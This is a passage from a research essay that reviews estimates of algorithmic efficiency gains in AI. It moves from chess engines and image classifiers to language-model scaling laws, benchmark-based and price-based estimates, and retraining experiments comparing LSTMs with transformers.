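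Because old chess engines still run, testers can play them against new ones on equal hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1 on equivalent machines. On one major rating list, nearly all of the top engine's improvement between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. A Swedish list showed a larger jump because its organisers switched to faster computers at around the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Someone who saw only the Swedish ratings could have credited the whole jump to hardware.

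*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski, which found that hardware had been about twice as important as software for chess. Any such comparison depends partly on the machine used for testing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that some software improvements adapt a program to larger computers. Tests on old hardware can therefore understate software progress, because a modern engine may not benefit from those improvements there. Tests on new hardware can overstate it, because an old engine may be unable to use all of the machine's computing power.

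The apparent pace of progress also depends on the unit. Extra computing power adds fewer Elo points at high ratings than at low ones, so a constant gain of 50 points a year may be a growing efficiency gain when measured as a multiple of computing power. Grace warns that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Machine learning looked like one of the slower fields in Grace's survey, with steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy except in image recognition. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of about 15% in an image recognition contest where its rivals were at 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, told a colleague of Grace's that AlexNet used his well-established method and succeeded because of a very fast implementation on graphics chips. Machine learning progressed faster after 2013, according to AI Impacts, a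 research project that hosts a summary of the survey, so a forecast from the survey's accuracy trends would have missed the speedup.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained publicly available versions of well-known networks, stopped each one when it reached AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% (counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses), and counted the operations used. By 2019, the number of operations needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which they report as halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computation on chips, would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period.

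Five networks held the record in turn after AlexNet.

| Network | Training efficiency relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 44 | 1.8 |

The gains came from a combination of several changes to the networks' structure, the choice of a suitable size, and automated architecture search, which Zoph and Le had introduced. Part of EfficientNet's advantage came from such a search, but the measurement includes only the final training run, not the compute used to design the network.

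The exact factor also depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown think they underestimated overall progress because they started counting only with AlexNet. Matching AlexNet with 2011 methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44-fold figure leaves out that saving. In the terms used earlier, they measured catch-up progress. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. For Go and the video game Dota 2, they had only brief comparisons within single companies.

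The largest training runs used about 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012. Hernandez and Brown multiply this by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Algorithms contributed far less than the growth in physical compute, which came mostly from spending more money and using more chips at once.

### A statistical estimate for image classifiers

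Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took a different approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected published results for more than a hundred image classifiers and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The part that concerns compute is

$$C = \text{constant} + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

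where *C* is the logarithm of effective compute on the equation's own scale. One year of better methods raises *C* by 0.159. Doubling the compute raises it by 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. So better methods provide the equivalent of a doubling in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8 months.

When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamplings of the data, the average doubling time for efficiency was 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Efficiency could therefore have been growing anywhere from 1.4-fold to about tenfold a year. The equation assumes a constant pace because the sample was too small to show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

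The easy target set by AlexNet's accuracy can explain only a little of the gap between the two studies. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (counting only the network's top guess), 5.4 months for 84% and less than one month for 88%. At AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the model still implies a halving time of less than 8 months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. The gap may also come partly from Hernandez and Brown retraining AlexNet with modern code that set its initial parameters better, which made the old network look more efficient than it had been. In any case, 16 months is well inside the 4-to-25-month interval.

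According to the model, algorithms account for between 25% and 71% of the improvement in accuracy, depending on the two networks compared. Their share was highest in the early years, and compute became more important later.

Some newer methods work well only with a lot of compute. In 2022 Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, and cut its error rate by more than half without extra data or compute. He also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a recent design for images, with the same compute as the old network, but it did poorly. Researchers have since looked for similar scale-dependent gains in language models.

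### Learning from fewer attempts

Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, so progress can also mean learning from less experience. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as the inverse of the number of steps of experience a system needs to reach a fixed score. Dorner took the step counts from published training curves instead of rerunning the experiments.

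On 57 Atari video games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. For simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the system received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

Progress on the Atari games nearly stopped in 2016. It resumed in 2017, after researchers began training programs to predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of just the average, and several more improvements quickly followed. Dorner suggests that this breakthrough made further gains easy to find. Two of the best 2019 results for learning from very little experience essentially used a 2017 program with different settings. Part of the measured progress therefore came from researchers paying attention to a goal they had neglected.

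A system can learn from fewer games by using a larger network or going over each game more often, but both take more compute, so a gain in sample efficiency isn't necessarily a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Using more compute to learn from less experience matters most for real robots, where experience is slow and expensive to collect.

### What carries over to AI research

The rates are easier to compare as doubling times, converted here from yearly rates or total gains where necessary.

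| What improved | Source | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 6 years |
| Median textbook algorithm, a million items | Sherry and Thompson | 5 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 3.4 years |
| SAT solvers, 2007–2011 | Grace | 3.2 years |
| Training to AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown | 16 months |
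| Mixed-integer programming, earlier commercial solvers | Bixby's data in Hernandez and Brown | 13 months |
| Image classifiers, training | Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months |

Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. This estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that one doubling is enough. It is also based on the speed of human researchers, and Grace expected AI researchers to be more productive.

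Neural network training resembles solvers more than textbook algorithms because it combines many separate techniques and has no known optimum. A stream of modest gains therefore seems more likely than one final solution. Bixby's data are smooth partly because they average over many problems, and a general AI system's overall ability is also an average over many skills. But the jumps in chess and the Atari games show that progress can be uneven even in fields with many contributors.

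The figures for AI probably overstate how fast an arbitrary task would improve, because researchers measure progress where there has been some. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that all of their tasks had attracted heavy investment and seen large advances. Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their algorithm families from textbooks, and half of those families had barely improved. The bias is less serious for a forecast about AI training, because training efficiency clearly has improved quickly, but that doesn't guarantee the pace will last.

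The effort behind these gains was also growing. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so the rates were not measured in a field with a fixed staff. Some economists have used the chess and vision data to estimate returns to research, which requires figures for both effort and gains.

Hardware also improved throughout the period, and the software gains may have depended on it. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson asks why the two have advanced at such similar rates. The explanation he thinks roughly fits is that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. If so, freezing the supply of chips would eventually slow software progress, even with unlimited AI researchers. Parallel algorithms, which split work across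 many processors, should also keep improving quickly while others slow down, because recent hardware gains have mostly been in parallel computing. Neural networks train on parallel chips, which improved throughout the years these studies cover, so the studies can't show how quickly training methods would improve without better hardware.

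## Statistical estimates for language models

Hernandez and Brown retrained old image classifiers and counted the operations. Doing the same with leading language models would cost many millions of dollars, and companies rarely publish the code and data. Most estimates for language models therefore come from records of released models. For each model, an analyst needs a release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of the training compute, which companies often keep secret.

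Some analysts fit an equation that predicts ability from compute and release date, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. Others pick a level of ability and measure how fast the minimum compute needed to reach it falls. Epoch AI collected published estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training and found that their error ranges stretch from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### A scaling law with a time trend

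Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the foundational estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest took over 100 million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

Ability was measured by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

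Earlier research had found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text, a relationship called a scaling law. Ho and his co-authors added a time trend to each part of it:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text, *Y* the publication date and *Y*₀ a reference year. The left-hand term is the error from having too few parameters, and the right-hand term is the error from having too little text. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra parameters and text reduce these errors. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods reduce them when the model and its training text stay the same size.

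A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as a larger model and more text. The number of "effective" parameters doubles every (α/*a*) ln 2 years, and the amount of effective text doubles every (β/*b*) ln 2 years. Since training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, the two growth rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{compute}}} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{parameters}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{text}}}$$

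If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

The fitted equation gave a halving time of 8.4 months for training compute, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months.

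The version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, kept the estimated halving time of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is wider than the earlier 95% interval, though a 90% interval would normally be narrower. Epoch AI attributes the difference to updated data. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than sevenfold with a halving time of 22 months and about a billionfold with one of 2 months.

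The interval is so wide largely because later models usually had both better methods and more compute, so many different ways of dividing the credit between the two fit the data about equally well. When the researchers left out all models that use the transformer architecture, the central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but they could no longer rule out zero progress.

### What the equation assumes

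The equation assumes that progress is steady and reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. This is unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 trained a model with anything like today's compute, but it means the largest gains are extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that its results are not good evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

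The equation also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Ho's essay for Epoch AI reports an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. If the developers with the best methods each year also used the most compute, the equation would attribute to compute part of what the methods achieved, and its estimate of efficiency gains would be too low. If the most skilled developers instead used little compute, the estimate would be too high. Ho accepts that efficiency might have grown as much as nine times more slowly than his study found.

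Even under the central estimate, better algorithms contributed less than growth in physical training compute, which increased about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. According to the study, 60–95% of the improvement in text prediction came from larger models and datasets, and 5–40% came from algorithms.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor measure of recent progress, because much of post-training is meant to improve other abilities, such as solving mathematical problems. Benchmarks measure those abilities more directly, but most are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

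Their equation gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and *s* controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models have scores on both benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) has 2.65.

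The next step is to separate compute from methods:

$$\text{ability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + q$$

The slope *k* is the ability gained from more compute with the same training recipe, and *q* is the quality of the recipe. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because each family contains models of several sizes trained in the same way. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so

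$$\text{yearly efficiency factor} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

This gives Ho and colleagues their central estimate, a sixfold gain a year. The estimate depends heavily on the slope *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Suppose that better recipes add 0.3 units of ability a year. To match that gain, a developer using the old recipe would need 4.5 times the compute if the slope is 0.20, but 12 times if it is 0.12, because each increase in compute then adds less ability. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range across the three model families is a factor of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

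### Following a fixed score

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a less mathematical method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) and looked only at catch-up progress. Measuring catch-up requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to observe because it depends on how a far larger model trained with the old methods would have performed.

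Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen score levels, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. In the median case, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, he estimated the rate at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

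Scher checked this against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it replaces some training compute with inference compute. Scher considers this a minor problem because running a model on one task usually costs little.

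Estimates for single capability levels range from a twofold gain a year to a 30,000-fold one, which shows how fragile the method is. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level and is estimated to have used a fraction of the compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. In an even more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. These gaps reflect differences between companies as well as progress over time.

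Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in a comment on Scher's post that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overstated the pace, partly because developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests, but he agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up.

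Scher and Shah also made forecasts for September 2026, which were much closer to each other than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher expected that training a model of about the same ability would take 20 times fewer operations, and Shah expected about 13 times fewer.

### Prices and parameters

Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for inference, but they do publish prices, which researchers can use to estimate inference efficiency instead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the price of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

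Prices also fall when chips improve or when sellers accept smaller profits. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same open model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the figure as 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and cautions that it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

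Prices per token can be misleading. Scher found that the price per token for a given index score fell about 82-fold a year by his weighting, but a model with a lower price per token may use far more tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about the same per token as the older model it beat, yet its long answers make it more expensive to use. The price of completing a benchmark includes those extra tokens. While older abilities became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

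Another approach uses parameter counts. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" for open language models. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 10. They later estimated that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about 11-fold a year. However, a developer can raise density by training a small model on much more text, so density can improve while training compute increases.

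### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors.

| Source | Quantity measured | Period | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a fixed text-prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) in the preprint; 1.5–64 (90%) at NeurIPS |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed ability across benchmarks, without distilled models | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 across model families |
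| Scher | Training compute to catch up with a fixed index score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%) around an overall estimate of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open models at a fixed score, after hardware gains | up to 2025 | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
| Densing law | Parameters for a fixed ability, open models | from 2023 | 11 | not comparable with the other intervals |

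Some of these results could be true at the same time. Training a small model for longer lowers training efficiency but reduces the compute needed for each later answer. Catching up can also be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower already knows that the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader reached it.

Distillation widens the gap. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute totals for those models omit the larger "teacher" model's compute. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones. His choice is right for estimating how soon a smaller company can obtain an ability. Excluding distilled models is more sensible when studying a feedback loop at fixed compute, since somebody first has to train the teacher, but it is difficult because companies often don't say which of their models are distilled.

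The choice of test probably raises recent estimates. Developers select training data that resembles popular benchmarks, and the questions sometimes appear in the data. The index that Scher used also includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. An old model may therefore score badly on an ability that its developers could have added with few extra resources. Ho thinks this tuning justifies only slightly more scepticism, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

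Progress may also have sped up after 2023, when the data for the original estimate end. That study left out post-training, the stage in which reasoning models learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. But the earlier comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 implies only a two- to fivefold gain a year on MMLU.

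Estimates that combine the evidence also differ. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled the price-based estimate with three estimates of training efficiency and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. If both rates lasted five years, Ho's would produce a 100,000-fold gain and Tadepalli's about a 100-fold gain. Tadepalli wanted the rate for inference but added the training estimates because the inference data were so sparse, so the pooled figure doesn't directly measure either kind of efficiency.

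### How much of the gain comes from algorithms

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that similar estimates may describe different things. He compares halving times of 8 months from the founding study, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the price data. He thinks each has a different explanation, and that none shows a long series of better learning algorithms.

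His objection to the 8-month figure concerns scale. Suppose the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the older LSTM architecture at 2018 model sizes, and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 sizes. Even if nobody changed an algorithm in between, the growth in model size would increase the transformer's advantage tenfold, and an equation with a time trend could record that increase as seven years of steady progress. One reply is that the dataset includes models of many sizes from each period, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is true in principle, but an interval of 2 to 22 months suggests that the data can't separate the effect of scale from progress over time well.

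Amodei wrote in 2025 that better methods were making training perhaps four times as efficient each year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes does not find believable. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, not the whole period. Amodei had also cited a lower rate from 2020, 1.68-fold a year, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for the compute needed to train image classifiers. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower then, because more of the easy discoveries were still available.

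Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. For example, a company's chips might do 60% of the work they are theoretically capable of. The company buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the share drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at full value, it counts the same improvement twice. This account fits published figures listed by a commenter for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, in which the share was between 30% and 55%, with no steady rise. Engineers did a lot of work on efficiency in those years, but much of it went into keeping larger clusters from becoming less efficient. The gains from such work are also limited, because no chip can do more than 100% of its theoretical maximum.

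Byrnes accepts the price-based estimate but attributes the fall in prices mainly to distillation. As the best large models improve, developers can distil them into better small models that match older, larger ones. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied with an example of two developers who distil different generations of Anthropic's largest model. One might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score, while the other, with a better teacher, might need only 40 billion. The commenter accepted that this would keep lowering the cost of reaching a fixed score. The example supports Byrnes's explanation and implies that prices would fall more slowly if the large models stopped improving.

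Better data is harder to separate from better algorithms than these arguments suggest. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and cited this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had 2.1 terabytes of books available, while the other two families used a collection with about 0.1 terabytes, which could also explain the result. The example is also evidence against equations that assume all developers improve together, since the older model was more efficient.

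Another commenter argued that the distinction no longer holds when an AI system produces its own training data. A program such as AlphaZero learns from games that its own algorithm generates. The same is partly true of language models that practise on problems with checkable answers. People still have to write many of these problems, but the problems would be of little use without a training method that can learn from them.

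Ho has his own doubts about a tenfold yearly rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI's essay calls this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements help explain the gap, but he isn't sure they are enough.

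## Retraining experiments

Retraining experiments can separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger training run, which is hard to do using records of released models. Researchers train one model with an innovation and another without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used such experiments to look for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the founding statistical study implied for the years up to 2023.

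### Replacing one component at a time

The researchers began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component with an older version, retrained the model with several sizes of training step, and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5% on average. This is poor, but it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

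| Newer component | Older component | Factor saved in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation | Marking them with fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
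| A simpler rescaling formula | The original formula | 1.09 |
| Shrinking the training steps along a cosine curve | Other schedules | under 1.05 |

These savings overlap. When the researchers reversed everything in the table except the optimizer at once, the older model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate factors predicts 3.55. (Comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.) They offer the analogy that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates the value of each.

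A bigger change came in 2017, when the transformer began to replace the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens and can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a loss of 5.3. The researchers took estimates from other papers for three improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four factors give about 76. The statistical estimate is 290 times as large.

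### Two curves with different slopes

The missing gain could exist only in larger runs. To find out, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each architecture reached with a given amount of compute, *C*:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

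No model can reduce the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that level shrinks as compute grows. Halving it takes about 2,400 times as much compute with a 2017-style transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the transformer saves. The saving is proportional to *C* raised to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run.

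| Transformer's training compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement. In a very small run, it helps about as much as several ordinary changes combined. In the largest run in the table, it cuts the compute needed about 600-fold.

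Most later refinements save nearly the same factor at any size, because they barely change the exponent. A transformer with all the modern components had an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on the exponent.

The second scale-dependent improvement was a rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team recommended a more even division, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model it trained. For the same increase in compute, its published formulas give a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ operations, but in larger runs the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows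 with the size of the run.

### Extending the curves to 2023

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* then extends these results to a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for 2023. In the paper's revised version, the total gain since 2012 is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling, and the 2.6 from all the changes that improve efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, the first two account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

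These totals have changed a lot between versions. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a gain of 6,930 instead of 3,360. The scale-dependent share has changed much less. It was close to 90% in the ICML version and 91% for the largest runs of 2025 in an earlier summary of the work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

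A small error in slope produces a large error in the total because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the target. If the researchers keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations but change the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the statistical study's 22,000, which is about 45 times the low end.

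The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper and the transformer's advantage smaller. The team did check that a two-layer LSTM was no better than the one-layer version they used.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the researchers tested six components, while the best-documented recent models rely on many others, including the optimizer Muon, which it credits with a twofold saving. Since the study stops at 2023, the objection is a reason not to apply its small 2.6-fold factor to later years, but it doesn't affect the comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

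Another problem is that the study treats the twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models as the same at every scale. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, argues that comparisons between kinds of model underestimate the gain unless each kind gets its own best ratio of text to parameters. One other paper estimated a 7-fold saving at 10²² operations, and another estimated a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. In both, the saving grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the historical gain depends on scale.

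### Why there is no single yearly rate

When savings depend on scale, the yearly rate of efficiency gains depends on the size of the training run and on the older method used for comparison. The curves imply a gain of about 2.1-fold a year for developers who moved to ever larger runs between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, who led the study, gives a total gain of 155-fold, or 1.58-fold a year, for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

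The choice of older method can matter even more. Suppose that a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency rises by 63% a year, even though nobody has discovered anything new. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the models stay twice as efficient from year to year, using the study's estimate for mixture-of-experts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggested that this effect might be behind the 8-month halving time, and the experiments show that it is large enough to matter.

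### Separating models from data

Unlike these experiments, the one described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) changed the training text. Its researchers chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They couldn't compare losses across different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

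At the largest size, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while improvements in models over the same span reduced it 3.7-fold. The oldest dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to choose text likely to improve a model.

The product of the gains, 44-fold, again didn't match the measured improvement from the oldest model and text to the newest, which was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The test scores themselves showed little interaction between model and data, so some of the difference may come from converting scores into compute.

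The efficiency gain from better data may shrink with scale, whereas the gain from the transformer grows. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to read the same passages dozens of times. Dwarkesh Podcast also warns against dismissing the model improvements, since many are meant to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments would not reveal.

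### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public competition to speed up nanoGPT training is a natural experiment in efficiency at one fixed model size. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. They all use the same data, and the model may use no more than about 124 million parameters per token. Every record comes with its code and training log.

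METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the total speed-up at 31-fold by April 2026, less than two years after the competition began. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3, and ideas invented for the competition a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress was therefore catching up with what other researchers already knew, which is why Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Spreading it over the competition's lifetime would give more than fivefold a year.

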